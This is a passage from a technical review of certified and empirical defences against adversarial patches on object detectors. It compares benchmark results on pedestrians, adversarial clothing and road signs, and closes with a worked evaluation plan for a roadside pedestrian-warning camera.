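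*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses no robust classifier. It draws evenly spaced lines across the image, 30 horizontal and 30 vertical. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side masked. The detector therefore runs on 120 masked images and once on the unmasked image, for a total of 121 passes.

For nearly any single patch, some lines miss it, and masking the side of such a line that contains the patch removes it completely. If the patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, a vertical line between them leaves the whole pedestrian visible. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, a horizontal line above it leaves only the head and shoulders visible, and one below it leaves only the legs. The detector has to recognise a person from that part alone. The masks are the same for every patch, so the defender doesn't need to know its size,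 shape or position.

The 121 passes usually find the same object many times. ObjectSeeker first deletes any box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. The usual IoU would not work well for this test, because a box around half a motorbike has a low IoU with the box around the whole motorbike, even though it lies entirely inside it. ObjectSeeker then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that encloses them all.

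An attacker who knows the procedure could try to exploit the deletion step. The patch can influence every box from the unmasked image, so it might produce a decoy box that causes the system to delete a good one. But the decoy can do this only if it covers more than 60% of the good box, which means that it usually overlaps the object too. Xiang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the share of the true box that some box in the output must cover:

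(0.6 × area of the good box − part of the good box outside the true box) / area of the true box

Suppose a person's true box is 40 by 100 pixels and, in a masked image, the detector draws a 40-by-40 box around the head and shoulders, entirely inside the true box. A decoy that deletes the smaller box must cover more than 960 of its 1,600 pixels, or more than 24% of the true box. If 200 pixels of the smaller box lie outside the true box, the bound falls to 19%.

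To certify an object in a test image, Xiang and colleagues check every permitted patch position. For each position, they look for a masked image in which the mask covers the whole patch and the detector finds a box with a high enough bound. In their main tests, any bound above zero is enough. Certification therefore guarantees that at least one box of the correct class will overlap the true box for any patch pattern at any permitted position, though the overlap may be very small.

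### Results by patch position

Xiang and colleagues used a square patch covering 1% of the image and three groups of positions. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, a patch "on the object" touches the object's box, and a "close" patch lies in between. The table gives the results with the detector YOLOR, and its last three columns show the percentage of objects certified. The confidence threshold was set so that the detector finds 80% of the objects in clean images (60% on COCO).

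| Dataset | Defence | Clean AP@50 | Far | Close | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker, class not certified | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| Pascal VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, class not certified | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
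| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

Without a defence, YOLOR's AP@50 was 94.3% on Pascal VOC, 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI, so ObjectSeeker lowers it by at most about 1.4 points. Smoothing YOLOv3 with Gaussian noise caused a 17-point drop. DetectorGuard's clean figures are similar to ObjectSeeker's, but it can't certify the class, and it raised false alarms on 5.2% of the clean Pascal VOC images and 2.4% of the clean COCO images.

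The "on the object" column is the relevant one for a person wearing a patch. Xiang and colleagues found identical results for all positions together, because an attacker who can choose any position does best by covering the object. With a patch on the object, nine out of ten objects in the KITTI driving scenes have no guarantee. The smoothed YOLOv3 had a similar certified recall on COCO (15.0%), for a perturbation 100 times smaller than a patch of this area. But its certificate required an IoU above 0.5, while ObjectSeeker's accepts any overlap.

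A good part of the score depends on this loose requirement. Xiang and colleagues also averaged their Pascal VOC results over stricter requirements, which ranged from covering a sliver of the object to covering nearly all of it. With this averaging, the certified share fell from 58.9% to 34.5% for far patches and from 18.0% to 4.35% for patches on the object.

When the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, the results for patches far from or close to the object hardly changed, while those for patches on the object fell steadily. Making the patch longer and narrower had little effect. For 1% patches with sides in ratios up to 16 to 1, the certified share for patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

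ObjectSeeker needs much more computation than DetectorGuard, which takes about twice as long as the undefended detector. When running time was limited to less than about 20 times that of the undefended detector, DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker. With ten lines in each direction instead of the default 30, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds on one graphics card for an image 1,280 pixels wide. Using eight cards reduced this to 117 milliseconds, and also shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced it to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames a second. The certified share for far patches fell only from 58.8% to 58.4% at 640 pixels, but dropped to 41.2% at 320. The default setting would probably take over two seconds on one card with large images, because it triples the number of masked images.

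### Limits that no method can remove

Every patch certificate must assume a limit on the area the attacker can change, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image. For a hiding attack, the limit must also be small enough to leave part of the object visible. If a patch can cover a person completely, the attacker can paint an empty street over the person, and no detector can distinguish the result from a street that is actually empty. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than a patch covering 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% on Pascal VOC. A certificate that allows such a patch anywhere in the image therefore cannot protect roughly half of the COCO objects.

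The earlier argument about norm balls, in which a blend of two images would need two different answers, has a counterpart for patches. If two photographs 224 pixels wide need different labels, a composite of the left half of one and the right half of the other differs from each original only in a strip 112 pixels wide. A classifier that certified both originals against strips of that width would have to give the composite two labels.

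For strips that run from top to bottom, the vote-counting limit of 93 pixels is therefore close to the best possible, and using bands one pixel wide would raise it to 111. For square patches, the 93-pixel limit comes from the method, which counts only width. A square 94 pixels wide leaves 82% of the picture visible, and the argument about composites does not rule out a certificate for it.

For a detector, the two images are a street with a person and the same street without one. Suppose the person's box is again 40 by 100 pixels in an image of 416 by 416. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers 1.4% of the image, can replace the person's upper half with street background. A patch of the same size can add the person's lower half to the empty street. Both attacks produce the same image, so if the attacker may use a patch of this size, no detector can be guaranteed both to find the person and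 to report no one in the empty street.

ObjectSeeker avoids the contradiction by guaranteeing only that the detector still outputs some box on the object. It gives no guarantee against false boxes, so a fabrication attack remains possible. Part of this weakness is unavoidable for larger patches. For smaller patches, a certificate covering the whole output may be possible, but ObjectSeeker's masks do not provide one.

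### Limits of present methods

The assumption of a single patch is made partly to limit computation. With one patch on each side of a pedestrian, no single vertical line lets ObjectSeeker mask both patches and leave the pedestrian visible, and the later DisPatch study measured ObjectSeeker's losses on images with several patches. Xiang and colleagues extended the method by combining every two masks from a set of 40. The default set of 120 would give more than 7,000 pairs per image. They tested two patches of 0.5% each on 200 Pascal VOC images and certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were on it. There were so many possible patch positions that they checked only one combination in 2,500, so these figures are not full certificates.

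Classifiers have the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any test image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. PatchCleanser and CertMask also need the maximum patch size in advance, because a patch larger than every mask stays partly visible in every copy. ObjectSeeker and the vote over bands can run without a maximum size, but stating a certificate still requires choosing one.

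Better rules for merging boxes could improve the surviving box. A box that covers the entire image would satisfy ObjectSeeker's main certificate, although it would not help a car locate the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues built a second version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, and it certified 48.3% of objects on Pascal VOC and 37.8% on COCO. This version works only for far patches, because a box around half a person rarely overlaps the whole person well enough.

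An operator also can't use ObjectSeeker's certificate to check whether the detector would still find a particular pedestrian in front of the camera. Certifying an object requires comparing the predicted boxes with the true one, which is known only for test images. The certified share is therefore an estimate for similar scenes.

The threat model ignores the limits of printing and lighting, so Xiang and colleagues call their certificates too conservative for physical attacks. But it also requires every pixel outside the patch to stay exactly the same. A printed patch would break that condition if it were bright enough to change the camera's automatic exposure, or if image compression spread its edge into the surroundings.

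Clothing shows how much a certificate depends on the assumed patch area. A patterned shirt and trousers cover most of the visible body, so the masks that remove them leave little more than the head or the shoes. The certificate must also hold for any colours, including clothes that exactly match the street behind the wearer. A detector could still meet this requirement by recognising people from the head alone, but it would have to detect small, isolated parts much better than YOLOR did in these tests.

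## Choosing and testing a defence for an object detector

### Certificates for scenes that already contain a patch

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image for which the model gives a different answer. People often describe it as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial image, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is true only if the model's current answer is correct. If a patch in the camera frame has already changed the answer, the nearest image with a different answer may be the clean one, and the certificate then applies to a wrong answer. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class for every image, always with 75% of the votes. With noise of σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula would certify every one of its answers to a radius of 0.17.

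A smoothed detector can also certify a wrong output. Suppose a pedestrian wearing a conspicuous patch walks past the smoothed detector from 2020, and it misses them in all 2,000 noisy copies of the image. The method then certifies the empty output for a radius of 0.36. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that no further change to the image within that radius would make the detector find the pedestrian.

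A certificate on an attacked image is useful when the attack is smaller than the certified radius, because the clean scene then lies within that radius and must give the same output. A patch covering 1% of the image has a size of about 36, which is 100 times the certified radius of 0.36. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate carries no information about whether someone has attacked the image, but this is too strong if the attacker stays within the assumed limit. Some patch certificates for classifiers, such as the vote over bands, rule out that a patch of the assumed width changed the answer.

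They also suggest that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator. For detectors this signal is nearly useless at present, because the smoothed YOLOv3 could certify only 15% of the objects in ordinary photographs, so an alarm for every uncertified object would sound almost constantly. Their advice to keep the radii secret is more practical, since an attacker can use them to guide the search for a successful attack.

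Cullen and colleagues accept that a small guarantee is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other safeguards. Stating the budget in plain terms would help. For the 2020 detector, it is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white.

### Eleven patch defences on the same images

Most defences for detectors come with no certificate. They look for the patch, erase it and pass the repaired image to an ordinary detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences of this kind and two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on 94,000 test images with 94 kinds of patch.

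The table gives AP@50 for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The "lowest" column gives the worst result for any pairing of attack and detector. The times are approximate.

| Defence | What it looks for | No patch | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Blocks that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
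| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on them | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra object class | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Patch outlines, using a trained network | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Unusually dense detail | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
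| Zmask | Overactive features inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.4 s |
| DIFFender | Regions that an image generator would redraw differently | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

The best choice of defence depends on the detector. NutNet has the best mean, the best worst case and a short running time. On YOLOv7, however, it lowered AP@50 for unpatched people from 95.6% to 87.2%, and under attack the detector did slightly worse with NutNet (63.7%) than without it (65.1%). Zheng and colleagues observed that NutNet tends to mistake background for patches, which may explain the loss. An operator using YOLOv7 would have done better with NAPGuard.

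Defences that learn what a patch looks like may fail on an unfamiliar one. A detector protected by SAC scored 4.2% against the AdvCloak attack. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, leaving AdvCloak out, the score rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised Adyolo's score only from 18.3% to 22.4%, so a wider training set does not reliably solve the problem.

Patches that resemble a dog or another everyday picture are harder for a defence to find. Against two such attacks, SAC gained almost nothing and NutNet gained 7 to 10 points. But these patches are also much weaker, and left the undefended detectors at 71% to 73%.

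A defence that locates patches more accurately does not necessarily protect the detector better. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. Larger patches were easier to find, but the defended detectors did worse against them, probably because erasing a large patch also erases much of the person.

Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences using knowledge of how they work. SAC was easy to defeat, while PAD remained effective. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, and an attacker could evade LGS by making the patch's pattern smoother. Jedi and Zmask also remained fairly effective, because a patch that avoids the properties they detect loses much of its effect on the object detector.

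PAD's good result deserves some suspicion. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard for an attacker to calculate, and they attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness of its image generator. Both features make the attacker's calculation harder, but a different kind of search might still find an effective patch.

PAD also did worse in the printed test, where many defences overtook it. For this test, Zheng and colleagues collected 540 frames of 30 kinds of printed patch, filmed at five light levels, three distances and various angles. PAD found the patches but also mistook people for patches and erased them. LGS and NAPGuard removed patches that had fooled the detector. All the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly.

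### Repainting the image instead of erasing the patch

Erasing part of an image can do harm of its own, as PAD's mistakes show. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, try to avoid this by replacing suspicious areas with plausible new content. DisPatch uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can fill a gap from the surrounding picture. It processes each image as follows:

1. Divide the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares.
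2. Hide the white squares and let the generator fill them in from the black ones, then do the reverse.
3. Combine the filled-in squares into one completely repainted image.
4. Measure how much each pixel differs from the original, and smooth out small fluctuations.
5. Sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a little and those that changed a lot.
6. Keep the original pixels in the first group and use the repainted ones in the second.

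The generator learned from clean photographs, so it reproduces ordinary clothes and streets fairly closely but not adversarial patterns. DisPatch therefore needs no examples of patches. Step 5 always produces two groups, so DisPatch also repaints parts of unpatched images, but this seems to do little damage. Averaged over three detectors, AP@50 on clean images was 95.1% with DisPatch and 93.9% without it, although the share of people found, averaged over stricter overlap requirements, fell by about one percentage point.

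Ma and colleagues tested defences against three digital attacks, with a patch on every person in the image. DisPatch reached an average AP@50 of 89.3%, compared with 87.2% for PAD, 83.4% for Jedi, 81.2% for NutNet and 68.6% with no defence. These attacks were milder than those in the larger benchmark, where undefended detectors averaged 30.7%. Jedi beat NutNet in these tests but finished well behind it in the larger benchmark. DisPatch's two-point lead over PAD is therefore weak evidence that it would also do better elsewhere.

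ObjectSeeker, which masks one side of the image at a time, did far worse. Under the patch attack on Faster R-CNN, it scored 18.4%, while the undefended detector scored 51.0%. Ma and colleagues blame the number of patches, since ObjectSeeker assumes only one and most of their images contained several. But when Zheng and colleagues tested it on the same detector with two patches per image, it scored 71.0%, compared with 41.0% with no defence.

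The number of patches alone probably can't explain this difference. ObjectSeeker adds boxes from masked images to those from the unmasked one, so it should still find roughly what the undefended detector finds, however many patches there are. But in the DisPatch study, it found far fewer people. Different confidence thresholds or rules for merging boxes may be responsible. According to both studies, ObjectSeeker's certificate doesn't cover images with several patches, so an operator who expects several should test it on such images first.

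For the printed test, Ma and colleagues attached a 30 cm by 30 cm patch to a person and selected 600 frames from videos filmed indoors, in sunlight and in shade. They counted the person as missed unless the detector was at least 90% confident, a strict threshold. Undefended YOLOv3 missed the person in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the setting. DisPatch reduced this to 17% to 26%, and NutNet to 23% to 27%. Faster R-CNN defended by DisPatch missed the person in at most 9% of frames.

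Fabrication attacks were harder to stop. In photographs of printed patches, the patches produced a false object in 42.4% of cases without a defence, 24.8% with DisPatch and 33.8% with PAD. In a digital test by Zheng and colleagues, PAD and NutNet stopped a false "person" completely. The digital test used one kind of patch aimed at one class, whereas the results from photographs include false objects of any class. Ma and colleagues noticed that Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes detected an object where PAD had left a black rectangle.

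The adaptive attack on DisPatch optimised patches to survive repainting. DisPatch missed parts of these patches, but they were also much weaker, and YOLOv3 with DisPatch still scored at least 84%. The aims of surviving repainting and fooling the detector apparently conflict. This is encouraging, but the test covered one form of adaptive attack on one detector, and the printed patches had not been designed to defeat DisPatch.

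DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for recorded footage, such as video that investigators search for a suspect.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

The clothes Zhang and colleagues made are a harder test because the pattern covers most of the body. They designed one set jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one adversarially trained at 4/255, and one protected by FNC, which limits the strength of the detector's internal features. They did not use seven other defences in the design. Two people between 178 and 188 cm tall wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from the camera.

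The table gives the percentage of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer. For comparison, it includes a set of clothes designed only against the undefended detector.

| Defence | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| IDBD (dense detail and sharp changes) | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| UDF (a protective border around the image) | 72.66 | 81.25 |
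| LGS | 28.12 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| APE (unusual internal features) | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 98.44 |

SAC and NAPGuard have the same figures as the undefended detector, so they probably found no patch to erase. NAPGuard was near the top of the patch benchmark, but its training on patches evidently did not prepare it for a whole outfit. Anyone who chose it from the benchmark alone would have no protection here.

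SAC can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In simulated scenes with random patterns on the clothes, it lowered AP@50 from 88.5% to 48.5%. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, so testing on those alone would not reveal the problem.

When the wearer faced the camera, all the defences missed them in more than 80% of frames. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on and showed less of the pattern. The averages in the table therefore understate the danger from someone who walks straight towards the camera.

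The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of 128 frames. With so few frames from only two people, a difference of a few points between defences means little, but the gap between 5% and 65% for the adversarially trained detector is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test NutNet, PAD or DisPatch on the clothes, so their results don't show how well those three would work.

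### Patches on road signs

Clothing is close to the worst case for a defender, and other targets give an attacker less room. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a test from 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. They worked out each sign's viewing angle and lighting so that software could add a patch as it would appear in the scene. The attacker knew the detector and made one patch for each class of sign.

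The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. "Trained" means adversarially trained on patches at random positions. The smallest patch is about 25 cm square.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | Trained | YOLOF | Trained | DINO | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 25 × 25 cm | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 1.8 |
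| 25 × 51 cm | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 3.6 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than earlier work suggested. This is a fair reading of the results for the first two patch sizes, but not for the largest, which made undefended detectors fail on half to almost three quarters of the signs. They argue that patches this big would attract attention, although that helps a driver-assistance system only if somebody removes the patch.

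For anyone planning a test, the more important finding is that simpler simulations gave much higher success rates for the patches. On a version with 11 broad classes of sign, the smallest patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 39.2% of the signs it would otherwise have detected. When the patch was pasted onto drawings of signs instead, as in many earlier studies, the figure was 73.1%. For the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the figures were 5.1% and 43.9%. Most of the difference came from the lighting, which dims the pattern and reduces its contrast.

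Training on patches worked better for road signs than for people, where training on square patches alone had given no benefit. A sign is flat and always looks much the same, which probably makes it easier to learn. However, the trained DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to certain patches and call for more research before anyone relies on the result. Patches designed for one sign had a 16.0% success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN, about three times that of patches designed for a whole class.

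Tests on production cars also give mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car tested, and worked every time in the other two.

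The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the patches came from publicly available detectors, and the attacker knew nothing about the system in the car. The 28 failures show that copying a published attack seldom works, but an attacker who had studied one of these cars might still succeed.

### Several frames and a second sensor

Wang and colleagues found that once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it usually keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed every time the system might recognise the sign, which likely explains some of the failures.

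Suppose a car keeps each sign it recognises in memory and has 20 chances to recognise a sign as it approaches. If a patch hides the sign with 90% probability each time, and the chances are independent, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that memory reduces the success rate of some published hiding attacks to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knows the detector. However, memory makes fabrication attacks more effective. Under the same assumptions, a patch that produces a false sign with only 10% probability each time would succeed at least once in 88% of approaches, and the car would then keep the false sign in memory.

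Consecutive frames are not independent, however, because the person, the patch and the light hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. A patch that works at one distance and angle will probably work in the next frame. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes an attack on pedestrian detectors mounted beside roads and tests it on Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and successive frames. The detector filtered out older attacks whose effect varied from frame to frame, but not the new one, which suppressed detection of the pedestrian consistently in all views. NAPGuard flagged one of 525 real-world images containing the new pattern.

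More frames from the same kind of camera therefore help against inconsistent attacks but add little against consistent ones. A sensor that doesn't depend on printed colours, such as a thermal camera or a laser scanner, is more likely to add new information. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all filmed their printed patterns with ordinary cameras, and laser scanners and radar can also be attacked.

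The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the system warns when either sensor detects a person, a hiding attack must defeat both, but the system also gives both sensors' false alarms. If it warns only when both detect a person, defeating the camera is enough to hide someone.

### A roadside camera at 30 frames per second

Suppose a city wants a camera at a crossing to warn drivers about pedestrians. It delivers 30 frames a second, and the detector works on images of 416 by 416 pixels, in which a typical pedestrian fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels. The city first has to decide what it wants to withstand:

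- **Area:** a square patch whose edge is up to 0.3 times the diagonal of the person's box, which is 32 pixels here. It covers about 26% of the box and 0.6% of the image.
- **Number:** up to three patches in view at once.
- **Position:** anywhere on a person, or on a wall or pole beside them.
- **Pattern:** any printable colours, made by someone who knows the detector and the defence.

None of the nine defences that Zhang and colleagues tested withstood patterned clothes covering the whole body, so the city can't assume that a filter will stop them. It should list these clothes as a separate, unresolved risk and consider adding a second sensor.

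With this threat model, several candidates drop out before any testing:

| Defence | Fit with the threat model | Time per frame | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Patch is nearly 80 times the certified radius | 20 s for 2,000 passes | Reject |
| ObjectSeeker | Certificate assumes one patch | 40 ms on eight graphics cards | Reject |
| PAD | No fixed limit on size or number | About 30 s | Reject |
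| DisPatch | No fixed limit on size or number | 320 ms | Recorded video only |
| NutNet | No fixed limit on size or number | About 70 ms | Test |
| Patch-trained detector | Trained on patches on people, not beside them | No added time | Test |

A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so even NutNet is too slow to process all of them on one processor. But the city can give a timely warning without processing every frame. If NutNet and the detector together take less than 100 milliseconds, the system can process every third frame, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 cm between processed frames. DisPatch would process about three frames a second, but only with a data-centre card at the crossing. These processing times were measured on other hardware, so the city should measure them again on its own.

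The remaining options are NutNet and a detector trained on patches, for example with the PBCAT method of Li and colleagues. The city could also combine them, but it should then test the combination as a single system, because the clothes designed against three versions of a detector show that one pattern can defeat several defences together.

For the clean test, the city should record unaltered video at the crossing by day, at night and in rain, including people in loud shirts, people carrying posters and people partly hidden by parked cars, because SAC and PAD worsened results on people, not on empty streets. The city should measure the share of pedestrians found at the confidence threshold it will use, and count the false alarms. At ten processed frames a second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means about 86 a day.

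**Adaptive test.** The testers should make new patches against the complete system, with full knowledge of it, for each permitted size, number and position. They should also test plain grey squares of the same size, to show how much of the drop in detection comes from covering the person. The worst result matters more than the average. In the benchmark, NutNet's average was 21 points higher than its worst result. The city should also include fabrication attacks, and repeat the whole test after every update, because new patches still weakened the detectors that Bayer and colleagues had hardened.

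For the printed test, several people of different heights should wear the strongest patches from the adaptive test and cross the road at different hours. The testers should report walks towards the camera separately, because that direction is the most dangerous and an average over all directions would hide its results. They should also pass or fail each crossing as a whole, for example by requiring the warning to start within one second of the person stepping off the kerb.

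The number of crossings determines how much the city can conclude. If the system misses nobody in 60 independent crossings, the city can be 95% confident that the true miss rate under those conditions is below 5%. Sixty frames from one crossing would not support that figure, because they show the same person in the same clothes and nearly the same light.
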